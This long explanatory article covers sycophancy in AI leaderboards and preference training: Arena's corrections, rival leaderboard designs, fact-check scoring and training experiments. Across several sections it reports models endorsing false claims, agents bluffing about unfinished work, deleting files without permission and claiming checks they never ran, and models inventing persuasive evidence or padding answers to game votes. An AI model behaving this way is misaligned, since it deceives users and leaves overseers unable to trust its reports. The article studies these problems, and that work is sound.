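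The researchers work for Meta, which trains models on human preferences and has used Arena to promote them, so a finding that preference data seldom rewards flattery is convenient for the company. Three of them helped create Community Alignment, the dataset that came out best. But they published the large Arena margin alongside the small ones and released their code. Their results also suggest that other steps developers control contribute to inappropriate agreement. In one experiment, a small model agreed inappropriately somewhat more often when trained with automated judges instructed to favor values such as supportiveness than when trained with judges given the opposite instructions.

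### Agreement when there is no fact to check

Many people ask chatbots for advice on matters that have no agreed correct answer. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies social sycophancy, which it defines as excessive protection of a user's self-image. It looks for three habits in preference data: validating the user's feelings, offering vague suggestions instead of clear guidance, and accepting the way the user frames the problem. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled the answers, and for each habit its labels matched the majority of three human experts at least 83% of the time.

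The researchers examined 1,445 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets, about a quarter of them from LMSYS. The preferred answers validated the user's feelings 38% of the time, compared with 33% for the rejected ones, and were vague 58% of the time, compared with 54%. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they accepted the user's framing. These gaps are small, like the overall margin in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study, and they too include cases where validation was appropriate, as it would be for someone grieving for a parent.

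An average can also hide a strong preference. In 10,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data, the preferred and rejected answers accepted the user's framing equally often, 55% of the time. In the half of the pairs drawn from data that rewards helpfulness, preferred answers accepted the framing 79% of the time and rejected ones 60%. In the half drawn from data that rewards harmlessness, preferred answers accepted it 31% of the time and rejected ones 49%, probably because many of the preferred answers were refusals. A regression with one coefficient for accepting the user's framing would estimate an effect near zero and adjust almost nothing, even though the effect was large in each half.

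### What a working correction would need

A correction would have to treat the same words differently depending on the claim. In the regression, this means multiplying agreement by a marker for whether the user needed correcting:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − t + style terms + δ × F × (a − b)))

F is 1 if the claim called for correction and 0 if it didn't. The variables a and b are 1 for an answer that went along with the claim and 0 for one that challenged it. If F is 0, agreement has no effect on the adjustment, so a model keeps the votes it wins by rightly agreeing. In the first example, the regression would assign the agreeable model's whole 8-point lead to δ. In the second, it would not change the sensible model's 17 points.

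The equation needs a value of F for every battle, and F can be hard to determine. The Arena conversations that contained any claim had an average of 2.5 claims, and a model may rightly accept one and wrongly accept another. The graders also disagreed about how common inappropriate agreement is. On the pairs that all three graded, Gemini 3 Flash Preview found it in 42.1% of answers and Gemini 3.1 Pro found it in 30.6%.

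Errors in F would weaken the correction or make it unfair. If the grader recognized only 60 of the 100 mistaken claims in the first example, the correction would remove about 5 of the 8 points. If it marked a sound claim as mistaken, the correction would penalize models that rightly accepted the claim. The choice of grader also matters because Arena would be using one competitor's model to help rank the others. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a grader may prefer its own style of answer and share other models' blind spots. If the grader missed a mistaken claim, models that accepted the claim would escape the correction.

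For some moral questions, researchers can detect sycophancy without deciding who is right, by checking whether a model sides with both people in a conflict when each one asks. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict, choosing posts where readers had sided with the writer. They had GPT-4o rewrite each story from the other person's point of view, then asked 11 models for a verdict on both versions. On average, the models told both people that they were not in the wrong in 48% of cases, with rates from 15% for Claude and Gemini to 68% for a small Llama model.

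Arena could apply this test to some of its own prompts by asking each model again from the opposite side. But the test needs a conflict with two sides, so it wouldn't help with a false date or an overpraised poem. The rewritten story must also mirror the original fairly, which is hard to guarantee when a language model writes it.

Developers face the same problem of context when they try to fix their models. When Cheng and colleagues told two models to validate only when appropriate, the models tended to validate in almost every case or almost none. A developer therefore could not rely on such an instruction to separate warranted from unwarranted agreement.

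### Whether voters are entitled to agreement

A defender of Arena could reply that voters who prefer agreement are entitled to it, since the site asks which answer best fits their needs and some people need support more than correction. This reply is strongest where the measured preference for agreement is largest. When someone describes a quarrel with a sister, "invalid" is a label that a language model assigns to that person's moral judgment, and it isn't obvious why that label should count for more than the person's vote.

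Voters also seem to reward agreement partly because they asked for it. When Arena users made a contested claim and signalled that they wanted validation, the more agreeable answer led by 18.8 points. When users made an invalid claim but invited criticism, the less agreeable answer led by 3.5 points, which could be chance.

A voter can knowingly choose comfort over accuracy only if they can tell which answer is accurate. Someone who believes a false claim votes for the answer that agrees with it because that answer seems right to them. According to *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), truthfulness is one of the traits people mention most when asked what they want from AI, although they may choose differently in use. Experiments on whether people want flattery at all have had mixed results. Most participants in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*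 (2026) chose a sycophantic chatbot, while participants in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) slightly disliked one that was more sycophantic than an ordinary model.

The way people are asked may also change what they prefer. Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, while Community Alignment was designed to study people's values. Its participants rewarded agreement much less than Arena's voters did. The two groups also saw different answers and came from different places, so the wording of the task may not be the cause. Even so, the preference recorded in an Arena battle is hard to treat as the only one people have.

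Sycophantic answers can also affect people other than the user. In one of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' examples, a tenant's daughter became ill after their landlord ignored mold, and the tenant plans to attack the landlord's ratings from several accounts. The sycophantic answer sympathizes and treats the plan as sharing the truth. The tenant may be grateful, but the landlord and everyone who reads the fake reviews cannot vote on the answer.

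The argument that voters' choices should stand is also hard to reconcile with style control. LMSYS introduced the adjustment so that scores would better reflect a model's "intrinsic ability", even though voters had chosen the longer answers. Someone who wants those choices to stand has a good reason to use the raw ranking, which Arena still publishes. But it would be odd for a ranking to discount votes won by length and keep votes won by endorsing a false claim, since a longer answer may at least contain more information.

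The defender has a stronger case on feelings and personal experience. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader counts sympathy as inappropriate agreement only if the answer also endorses something that needed correcting, so a correction built on it would leave most of those votes unchanged. Contested moral claims are harder to handle. Arena's voters favored agreement there by 19.6 points, and reasonable people disagree about whether the user needed correcting. Setting F to 1 for such claims would put the grader's moral views into the ranking, while setting it to 0 would let a model keep gaining votes by siding with each user.

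## Leaderboards designed to resist pleasing but wrong answers, 2025 and 2026

Statistical corrections adjust votes already cast. Starting in 2025, several companies instead tried to change the judgments themselves by recruiting different judges, checking the answers, or ranking models on something besides votes. Most information about these designs comes from the companies that built them, some of which sell services to the developers they rank.

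### Votes inside a real conversation

Scale AI's SEAL Showdown, which opened in September 2025, collects votes from people who are already using a chatbot. They talk to a model of their choice in Scale's own chat application, which occasionally prompts them to compare two answers. They can decline before seeing either one. If they accept, the model they were using and a rival model both answer, with their names hidden. The user picks left, right, "both good" or "both bad", and the conversation continues from the winning answer.

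A Showdown voter probably wanted the answer for some purpose, and a bad choice stays in the conversation. But users vote before they see any consequences, so a vote still counts if the winning answer later turns out to be wrong. Scale's report does not examine whether users came to regret their choices. The rival model also has to continue a conversation that another model shaped, so Scale adds a term to the Bradley–Terry model to account for which model was already in use.

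The regression also adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. Before any adjustment, an answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Part of that gap may arise because models that write long answers differ in other ways, as with cheerful tone on Arena. The full adjustment moved Google's wordy Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat from second to first. As on Arena, the regression has no term for whether an answer is true or agrees with the user, so it doesn't adjust for votes a model wins by endorsing mistakes.

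Scale allows each verified person one account, and users with fewer than 20 battles cast 95.3% of the votes, so a few committed voters would struggle to change a model's rank. The users are young (median age 31), educated and unpaid. A Scale manager told Bloomberg, in *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025), that contributors take part for free access to models that would cost hundreds of dollars a month. Surge AI criticizes a similar exchange at Arena, calling a vote the toll for free access.

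Most Showdown questions are ordinary conversation, while coding makes up 12.4% and reasoning 4.0%. Voters can judge easy questions better than hard ones, but strong models probably differ less on them, so style can have more influence on the votes. In a copy of the ranking from March 2026, Scale placed GPT-5's chat version eighth and a version that reasons before answering 24th out of 26. That order may be right for people who want a quick, friendly reply, but it is a poor guide to which version is more likely to answer a difficult question correctly.

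Scale's rules for entering models differ more from Arena's. Its public ranking includes only models that are publicly available, displays every score for at least 30 days, and gives 30 days' notice before removing a model. A developer therefore can't show voters ten unreleased variants on the public ranking and publish only the best. Scale also promises not to give outsiders the votes behind the ranking, or similar data less than 60 days old. The delay makes it harder for a developer to train on prompts that are about to recur. It does little to prevent flattery, because developers can learn voters' taste for agreeable answers just as well from two-month-old votes.

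### Surge's audit and its expert graders

Surge AI thinks regression can't correct for the poor judgment of Arena's voters. In the earlier of its two posts, it reports analyzing 500 Arena votes and disagreeing with 52% of them. One vote went to an answer that treated a 9-inch round cake pan as the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The voter could have caught the mistake by calculating the areas, which are about 64 and 117 square inches.

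The 52% figure is hard to interpret. Surge does not explain how it chose the 500 votes, who judged them, or whether the judges could see which answer had won. Sampling error is only about plus or minus four points, but the way Surge counted ties could matter much more. If it compared only clear choices between two answers, 52% disagreement means the voters did no better than chance. If it compared all four voting options, random clicking would produce about 75% disagreement, so the voters did much better than chance. The choice of battles matters too, since careful judges often disagree about two good answers. The Berkeley experts who checked Arena's votes disagreed with each other in 10% to 21% of battles. Surge called the votes "52% wrong" in its headline, which treats every disagreement as the voter's mistake.

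Surge's alternative is Antidote, a leaderboard it launched in 2026. Surge asks experts to submit prompts from their past, such as a bug that once held them up, and then to grade models' answers in their own field. The experts often already know how the problem was resolved. They run the code, open the citations, and can spend hours on a single response.

In one example, a user asked how to repair dopamine receptors, and a model cited the medical database PubMed after every claim. The links worked, but the specialists who opened them found papers on other subjects. Another model separated what researchers know from what is still theory and identified which evidence came from rodents, and the raters judged that answer better. In a second example, the expert was a resident of the area near Latham, New York, who noticed that most of the restaurants in a confidently worded list of towns did not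 exist.

Both examples show that a knowledgeable reader can catch errors that look convincing to someone unfamiliar with the subject. Because Surge picked the examples, they don't show how often catching such errors changes a result. The post doesn't include the number of raters, prompts or comparisons, or any data that outsiders could re-grade.

Experts also have preferences of their own. Surge wants them to judge "taste" along with correctness and candor, and it objects to a fashionable prose style that crams four metaphors into five sentences. The judges for its separate writing leaderboard are screenwriters, poets and speechwriters who scored well on Surge's platform at both writing and judging writing. Selecting judges this way may produce consistent verdicts, but it also makes Surge's idea of good judgment part of the ranking. Wu and Aji's experts penalized short answers slightly more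 than the paid crowd did. Surge relies on its raters to see past length and formatting, and its post does not mention any statistical adjustment for either.

A developer could game Antidote by learning what its experts like. Surge sells training data and training environments, so a laboratory that bought judgments from the same pool of people would be training its model on the preferences of its future graders. Surge does not say in its post whether it keeps the people who produce training data separate from Antidote's graders. If the experts' preferences are sound, such training would help users and harm them only where the experts share a blind spot.

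### Judging after the outcome

Surge describes Antidote as a test of which answer a person would "still be glad you got a month later." Instead of waiting a month, the experts judge new answers to old questions, knowing how things turned out but not having followed those answers. This works nearly as well for a bug with a known cause, because the expert can see at once whether the model found the cause. But for advice about a quarrel or a career, nobody knows what would have happened if the expert had followed it.

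Hindsight can also make a judge unfair. If a program failed for a rare reason, a judge who knows that reason may favor an answer that happened to guess it over one that suggested checking the common causes first, even though the second answer would have helped more of the people who ask that question.

A stricter version would let ordinary users vote immediately and ask them to vote again after they had acted on the answer. Comparing the two votes would directly measure how much pleasing answers gain from being judged early. None of the leaderboards described here does this, and it would be difficult. If one voter in ten responded to a follow-up message a month later, a leaderboard would need 30,000 battles to collect 3,000 delayed votes on one model, and the model might be obsolete by then. People with complaints might be more likely to respond. Respondents would also know only how the advice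 they took worked out, which would depend partly on luck, as with investments.

A cheaper trial could recruit a few hundred people and use questions whose answers can be tested within days, such as those about repairs, recipes and travel plans. It could estimate how much immediate votes overrate agreeable answers, though it would not rank 400 models.

### Arena's harder questions

Arena has long published a separate ranking for hard prompts. In November 2025 it added categories for occupations and Arena Expert, which it describes as covering "expert-level problems, drawn from real work." "Expert" refers to the prompts, and Arena does not require voters to be experts. People who write specialist questions often know the field, so their votes may be better informed than average.

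Harder questions give strong models a better chance to outperform weaker ones. On Showdown, the difficult prompts that favored Claude's reasoning versions were too rare to affect the overall ranking. But answers to harder questions are also harder to check. In 2024, selecting hard prompts did not lower GPT-4o-mini's disputed rank, which fell only when LMSYS adjusted for length and formatting.

A developer could prepare for these rankings by collecting specialist questions and training on them, which would probably also improve the model's specialist knowledge. More worryingly, a developer could make the model sound like a specialist, with dense terminology and many citations, to voters who can't check them.

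### Letting a fact check overrule the vote

A leaderboard could check answers for errors, instead of finding voters who notice them, and prevent a false answer from beating a sound one. Suppose models A and B meet in 1,000 battles, and A is slightly more appealing but makes more mistakes. A fact-checker examines every pair of answers. If only one answer fails, the other wins regardless of the vote, and if both fail, the battle is a tie.

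| Result of the fact check | Battles | Voters chose A | Wins for A under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers pass | 850 | 430 | 430 |
| Only A's answer fails | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Only B's answer fails | 30 | 15 | 30 |
| Both answers fail | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 515 | 470 |

By votes alone, A wins 51.5% of the battles and leads by 10 Arena score points. Under the rule, A wins 47% and B leads by 21 points. Votes still decide the 850 battles with two sound answers, so B can't win by accuracy alone if people find its answers much less useful.

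B would still lead by 11 points, with A winning about 485 battles, if the checker missed 30% of the wrong answers and failed 5% of the sound ones. It would be a bigger problem if the checker made more errors on one model's answers than on the other's, for example because its sources covered American law better than French law.

Deciding which errors should fail an answer is hard. In 2026, Arena checked millions of claims from real conversations and found that 87% of those in its text ranking were true, with about five claims per answer. If errors occurred independently, a rule that failed an answer for any false claim would reject about half of all answers, since 0.87 to the fifth power is about 0.5. Errors probably cluster in some answers, so the real share would be lower, but the rule would still fail an answer for a wrong birth year just as it would for a dangerous drug dose.

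### Arena's factuality ranking

Arena adopted a softer version on 14 July 2026. It randomly samples battles, splits each answer into claims, and keeps those a web search could settle. Search agents (AI models that look things up) estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer whose claims have the higher average probability wins the factual comparison, and a larger gap counts as a stronger win. The first audit covered about 130,000 battles from the text ranking and 40,000 from a ranking of models with web access.

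Arena then fits one score per model to the votes and the factual comparisons together, giving the votes a weight of 75% and the facts 25%. With only two models, and with both parts averaged per battle, the combined result is simple:

A's combined share = 0.75 × A's share of votes + 0.25 × A's share of factual wins

In the example above, A has 51.5% of the votes. If factual comparisons count as ties unless exactly one answer fails, A gets 46.5% of the factual comparisons. Giving that score a 25% weight brings A's combined share to 50.25%, a lead of about 2 rating points. The strict rule put B ahead, but under this method B would lead only if the weight exceeded 30%. Arena's actual calculation uses graded margins, which could separate the two models more than this count does.

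Arena claims that models which are not factual "will be essentially unable to top the leaderboard." The claim is reasonable for closely matched models. The top ten models on the main list of 22 November 2026 were within 26 points of each other. By the same formula, a 26-point lead, which corresponds to 53.7% of the votes, disappears once the leader's factual share drops below about 39%. However, a model that won more than two thirds of the votes against a rival, a lead of 120 points, would stay ahead even if it lost every factual comparison.

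Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as the factual weight rose. This doesn't show that voters prefer falsehoods, because Arena found only a weak positive correlation between the two scores, and the leaders on one measure will usually fall when a weakly related one is mixed in. The pattern by company is more informative. OpenAI's and xAI's models rose or held steady, Anthropic's and Google's fell or held steady, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 dropped heavily. Arena also reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 models remain its most factual, and that OpenAI is the only company whose models have steadily become more factual as votes for them rose.

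These results are the best evidence so far that a public ranking can fail to track accuracy. A company can rise in a vote-based ranking for a year while its models' factual accuracy stays about the same. The results depend on Arena's search agents, though. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) warns that the checking is "very pedantic" and may not match what people find useful, which is why Arena stopped at 25%.

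A developer could raise its model's factual score without removing any errors by adding true but trivial claims. Arena averages over claims, so an answer with four true claims and one false one scores about 80%, and five more trivial true claims raise it to about 90%. A model could also make fewer claims. An answer with no claims ties on factuality with one whose claims are true and beats one whose claims are false. Arena accepts this because it expects voters to punish uninformative answers, which seems right for a question about history but less certain for a request for advice.

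Arena's checker skips opinions, so it would not mark down an answer that called a weak essay a masterpiece. In one Arena battle that Surge describes, a user wanted to turn $1,200 into $12 billion in five years. The winning answer called this a thrilling challenge and gave a plan with sample portfolios, while the losing answer explained that it was mathematically impossible. A search could expose the figures the winning answer invented about real Indian companies, but its encouragement is harder to check.

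Gemini 2.5 shows the same gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro endorsed dubious claims more often than any other model that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested, yet the Gemini 2.5 family has the best factual record of Google's models on Arena. A model can be relatively accurate in its own statements and still tend not to contradict users.

The factuality ranking is off by default, as style control once was, so developers have little reason to care about it yet.

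### Agents that claim to have finished

Pleasing but wrong answers can do more damage when a model acts as an agent, carrying out a task with tools such as a command line or a web browser, because a user who reads that the work is complete may not check it. In June, Arena (2026) began ranking agents without battles. It assigns a model to each session at random, records how the session went, and compares the model's average result with the average over a baseline mix of models. If users marked 62% of one model's tasks as successful and 55% across the mix, the model would score 7 percentage points above the baseline. Because models are assigned at random, the difference does not come from some models getting easier tasks.

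Arena started with five signals. Two of them, recovery from failed commands and calls to nonexistent tools, come from the computer. The other three depend on whether users press the approve button, praise the agent more than they complain, and accept its response to a correction. Users often give these signals after trying what the agent built, so their judgments should be better informed than a vote between two paragraphs. But an agent could improve on all three by flattering the user, and one that obeyed a mistaken correction would get credit for handling it well.

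Arena has observed that agents sometimes present incomplete work as complete, which it calls "bluffing", and that they usually drop their objections when the user insists. A user who doesn't notice the bluffing may well approve the work.

The Arena Alignment Index, introduced on 8 October 2026, measures some of this behavior separately. Arena compared 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions, or about 3,300 per model, and found that newer generations behaved better. Even the best models deleted files without permission and claimed to have run checks they had not run. The index also covers misattributed statements and false reports of finished work, which Arena calls deceptive completion. IT之家 reported that OpenAI had several models near the top of the first list, while Claude Opus 5.5 ranked sixth and Claude Fable ninth.

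Claims about finished work suit such a test because the session leaves a record. If an agent reports that it ran the tests and the log contains no such command, the claim is false whatever the user thinks of it. The index is much less useful for judging an agent that praises a bad business plan, since no log entry contradicts the praise. Developers could also optimize for the log itself, for instance by training an agent to run a meaningless check before announcing success.

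The index is separate from the other rankings and does not change them. On 22 November 2026, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) listed its signals as task completion, praise versus complaint, steerability and the reliability of commands, and Claude Fable 5.2 led it by 107 points. A buyer can check both lists, but if a developer advertises only its coding rank, a bluff that users failed to notice does not lower that rank.

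### A sycophancy score beside the rank

The same arrangement could work for chat. A leaderboard could keep the votes unchanged and show how often each model endorses false claims next to its rank. The blogger fargento, in *The missing column*, argues for showing an alignment score next to capability scores, because ordinary users also need to know whether a model will lie about whether a test passed.

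*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), from researchers at Prolific, tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviors, from honesty to manipulation. The public results page lists sycophancy as one of the behaviors. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scored the answers from 1 to 5. Prolific then had 50 people rate a sample, and their scores correlated with the judge's at 0.84. This is better evidence for the grading than Surge or Scale has published for its rankings, although it comes from the people who built the test.

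Claude graded Claude models among others, which could have biased the scores. Prolific measured how much its judges favored models from their own company and found a bias of 0.01 points on the five-point scale, too small to correct. But Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. Both findings may be right, because scoring conduct against a description leaves less room for taste than choosing the nicer of two replies.

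The researchers also found that models that did well on one behavior tended to do well on others, a pattern they describe as a general alignment factor. A single score might summarize a model fairly well, but a model that is honest in most respects could still score well overall while giving way when users insist. The separate sycophancy score is the useful one for the question of pleasing voters.

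With a separate score, unlike a penalty built into the rank, nobody has to decide how many points to deduct for a false endorsement, but developers can ignore it. The scenarios are also public and fixed, so a developer can train on them, and a model may learn to recognize a test. According to IT之家, Arena argued when it announced its October funding that fixed tests stop working once models can detect that they are being tested. Writing new scenarios each month would help, but it would make scores from different months harder to compare.

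### What the designs cost

The designs differ greatly in how much human attention each judgment takes, and so in how many judgments they can afford.

| Design | Published sample | Main cost | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL Showdown | 26 models, about 7,400 to 23,800 votes each | Free model access for users | Rankings and method, but not the votes |
| Antidote | Not given | Up to hours of expert time per response | Rankings and selected examples |
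| Arena's factuality ranking | About 170,000 battles, over 2 million claims | Several automated checks per claim | Method and a sample of claims |
| Arena Alignment Index | 27 models, 90,000 sessions | Running agents on users' tasks | Rankings |
| Prolific's alignment test | 24 models, 904 scenarios | Model calls and a small human check | Rankings and dataset |

The time experts can give limits how precise their rankings can be. By the earlier calculation, a score from 3,000 comparisons between evenly matched models has a standard error of about 6 points. At one hour per comparison, scoring one model this way would take one person a year and a half of full-time work. With 300 comparisons, the standard error is 20 points. The estimated gain from inappropriate agreement on Arena was between 3 and 16 points, so a small expert ranking could remove that bias and still place similar models in the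 wrong order by chance. Experts would do more good by estimating the size of the bias across all models, which needs far fewer judgments than ranking each one.

For another of its rankings, Prolific recruits about 500 people, chosen to reflect different kinds of users, and weights their answers to match the US population. This addresses the complaint that voters are mostly enthusiasts, but a representative sample of Americans would have no particular advantage in spotting an invented citation.

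### Who benefits, and who has checked

Scale and Surge sell data or human judgments to AI laboratories, and Arena sells them evaluations, so all three rank companies that are their customers or potential customers. Surge, for example, ranks Anthropic's models on its leaderboards and reports that it recruited researchers and organized expert review for an Anthropic project on automated alignment research. These business ties give each company a reason to persuade laboratories to buy its kind of judgment rather than the others', but they are not evidence that a payment changed a rank.

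There seems to be no independent evidence that any of these designs ranks pleasing but wrong answers lower than Arena's ordinary votes do. Scale, Surge and Arena each tested or described their own system. The nearest outside check is Zilinskas and colleagues' study of French votes, in which the kind of adjustment that Showdown borrowed did not bring the ranking closer to capability tests.

A fair trial would give every leaderboard the same pairs of answers, including some with planted errors and some that endorse a user's false claim, and count how often the sound answer wins on each. Wu and Aji did something similar with paid raters. Scale would need its users' consent to insert such pairs into their chats, because it would be showing them answers it knew to be wrong. Surge and Arena's fact-checkers could take the test without this problem, since neither needs unsuspecting users.

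## Whether training on votes produces flattery, 2026

A leaderboard that rewards agreement can make models more agreeable only if developers train on people's choices or select models by them, and if the resulting models are more willing to endorse mistakes. For years researchers mostly assumed that this happens. Sharma and colleagues had found that paid raters somewhat favored agreeable answers, and many later papers named preference training as the main source of sycophancy. Yang and colleagues point out that few of those papers tested the claim.

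### More convincing wrong answers, 2024

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model on Arena's votes and then tested how people judged its answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they built a reward model from the votes and used it to train Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the common name for this kind of post-training.) Each test question came with a passage of about 5,000 tokens and two possible answers, and the model had to pick one and argue for it.

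The researchers then hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge whether the model had picked the right answer. The evaluators had the passage and three minutes per question, and they earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a mistaken one. Most people would need about 15 minutes to read the whole passage, so the evaluators probably relied heavily on the model's argument.

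Training on the votes made evaluators accept the model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often, although the model was barely more accurate. The evaluators' error rate rose from 40.8% to 48.2%, close to chance. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, they accepted 46.7% of its answers before and 70.2% after.

Evaluators can err by accepting a wrong answer or by rejecting a right one, so these figures also show where the extra approval went. If the model's accuracy did not change at all, then

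extra wrong answers accepted + extra right answers accepted = 9.4 points

extra wrong answers accepted − extra right answers accepted = 7.4 points

The 9.4-point rise in approval works out to 8.4 points from wrong answers and 1 point from right ones. Even if accuracy had risen by two points, wrong answers would account for 7.4 points of the rise.

The model also invented evidence before the training, but that evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, its invented evidence was more persuasive. One evaluator cited made-up statistics in the model's argument as the reason for agreeing with it. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for correct answers instead, it became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the reward caused the problem, not the training method.

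Wen and colleagues trained another copy of the model with a reward model based on judgments from people who had no time limit. Evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose about as much, from 41.0% to 65.1%, so Arena's hurried voters were not the only cause of the increase. The experiment did not test flattery, because the evaluators had stated no opinion for the model to agree with. The model learned to make wrong answers look right, which is closer to the confident tone that Hosking and colleagues studied. Llama-2-7B was also weak by 2026 standards, and it might be easier for a stronger model to win approval by being correct.

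### Ten agents and their voters

In October 2026 Huang and colleagues came closer to testing what a developer does with votes on its own model. They gave ten AI agents, each running on a different company's model, the same NVIDIA base model, which had been trained to predict text but not to answer people. Each agent had six days and 1,000 hours of processor time to turn it into the best assistant it could. Conference visitors and people online then voted in blind comparisons of the resulting assistants.

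Each agent then received the questions, both answers and the votes from its model's 213 to 276 battles. The researchers gave no hint of what kinds of answers won votes. After three more days of training, the new models competed in a second round. NVIDIA's own assistant version of the base model competed in both rounds, so the researchers could measure the gap between it and each model, using style control.

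| Agent | How it used the votes | Median answer, first and second round (tokens) | Gap to NVIDIA's model, first and second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Trained on preferred answers | 61, 508 | −207, −35 |
| Step 5 Preview | Trained on preferred answers | 326, 322 | −160, −62 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | Did not train on them | 342, 460 | −92, −24 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Trained on preferred answers | 269, 375 | −156, −96 |
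| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers | 358, 382 | −113, −68 |
| Grok 4.7 | Trained on pairs | 454, 401 | −56, −46 |
| GLM-5.3 | Trained on preferred answers | 523, 414 | −70, −61 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Rewrote flawed answers and trained on those | 519, 305 | +1, +7 |
| Kimi K3 | Trained on pairs | 394, 468 | −112, −125 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Trained on pairs | 335, 322 | −69, −83 |

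Eight of the ten agents narrowed the gap, and the median gain was 28 points. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because all ten gaps depend on the rating of one reference model, NVIDIA's. In the first round, the 95% interval for that rating ran from 990 to 1200. If first-round voters happened to overrate NVIDIA's model by 28 points, the typical agent would seem to have improved by 28 points without changing. The models with the lowest first-round ratings also made most of the large gains. Some of them had probably been unlucky in the first round, and they had the most faults left to fix.

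The experiment had no control group, and Huang and colleagues caution that it does not isolate the effect of the votes, because the agents also had extra time and computing power. One unplanned comparison is the MiniMax agent, which trained on its own answers to public questions instead of on the votes and still made the third-largest gain.

### What the agents learned

The DeepSeek agent's model gained the most, and its answers became eight times as long. Its gap to NVIDIA's model shrank by 305 points without style control and by 172 with it. The 172-point gain isn't necessarily due to flattery or padding. In the first round, a fifth of this model's answers had fewer than 150 characters, about one long sentence, and many voters must have wanted more. Style control subtracts the average advantage of a longer answer, so it can't fully account for an answer too short to be useful.

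Some agents tried to exploit length. One concluded that it was "the only lever" on votes, and changed its model's instructions and training examples to produce longer answers. Another used a reward model to choose between versions, though by the agent's own measurement the reward model predicted votes about as well as length alone. But agents also used the votes to find real faults, such as incomplete answers, needless refusals and repeated text. The Astra agent's model stayed level with NVIDIA's model while its own median answer became about 40% shorter. In the second round, Huang and colleagues found no sign that any agent tried to manipulate the voting or persuade the voters.

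Across the ten models, larger gains in vote-based rating did not go with larger gains on capability tests (correlation −0.19). With so few models, chance could plausibly produce any correlation up to about 0.65 in size, so a moderate link in either direction remains possible.

The most alarming safety result came from the MiniMax agent, the only one that did not train on its votes. Its model's score on StrongREJECT, which measures how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests, rose from 2.6 to 24.5 out of 100. None of the other nine models' scores rose by more than half a point, and several fell. The worst decline in a vote-trained model was on a test of social bias, where the MiMo agent's model dropped from 84.7 to 56.5, mostly because it more often named a person when the question gave no basis for choosing one. The model's rating also fell, so voters did not reward the change.

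None of the 20 tests the researchers ran measured sycophancy. The closest was MASK, which measures whether a model stays honest under pressure to lie. Five of the nine vote-trained models improved on it and four declined, none by more than about two points. This is mildly reassuring about honesty, but a model that refuses to lie may still leave a user's false claim uncorrected.

### Too few votes to teach flattery

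An agent can learn about length from a few hundred votes, but hardly anything about agreement. The GLM agent received 236 battles, of which 178 had a winner. Across the experiment, the longer answer won 72% of such votes. At that rate, longer answers would have won about 128 to 50 in this agent's data, a gap that is obvious without statistics.

The signal for flattery would have been much weaker. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' sample from Arena, about a quarter of battles contained a claim by the user, and in about a fifth of those, exactly one answer inappropriately agreed with it. At those rates, the GLM agent would have seen about 12 such battles. The agreeing answer won about 55% of the time on Arena, so it would have won six or seven of the 12.

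A company with a million battles would have about 49,000 relevant ones, and the agreeing answer would win about 27,000 of them and lose about 22,000. A reward model could learn that difference even if nobody at the company looked for it. The experiment therefore can't rule out that training on votes makes models more flattering when developers have far more data.

Huang and colleagues released the models that the agents submitted, so other researchers could test both generations for sycophancy. With so few relevant votes, finding no change would mean little. A better experiment would use a much larger set of votes, give some agents the real votes and others a copy with the winners shuffled, and compare how often the resulting models endorsed false claims.

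### Sycophancy before preference training

Outsiders usually can't tell which stage of training made a model sycophantic, because developers release only the finished model. Yang and colleagues used SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three families of small models whose developers had published the intermediate versions. Each model had first learned to predict text, then trained on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then on preference data.

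The researchers gave every version the same three tests. In the first, they asked mathematical and medical questions, argued against the model's correct answers, and measured how often it switched to a wrong one. In the second, a user described their beliefs and asked which of two positions the model supported, so a model that ignored those beliefs would agree with the user about half the time. The third was ELEPHANT, which measures whether a model excessively protects users' self-image when they ask for advice. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses.

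| Test | Model | Base version | After example answers | After preference training | Change from preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up correct answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | −5.4 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | +3.3 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | −5.8 |
| Adopting the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 0.0 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | +2.2 |
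| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | +7.2 |
| Protecting the user's self-image | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | −2.4 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | +4.0 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | −0.8 |

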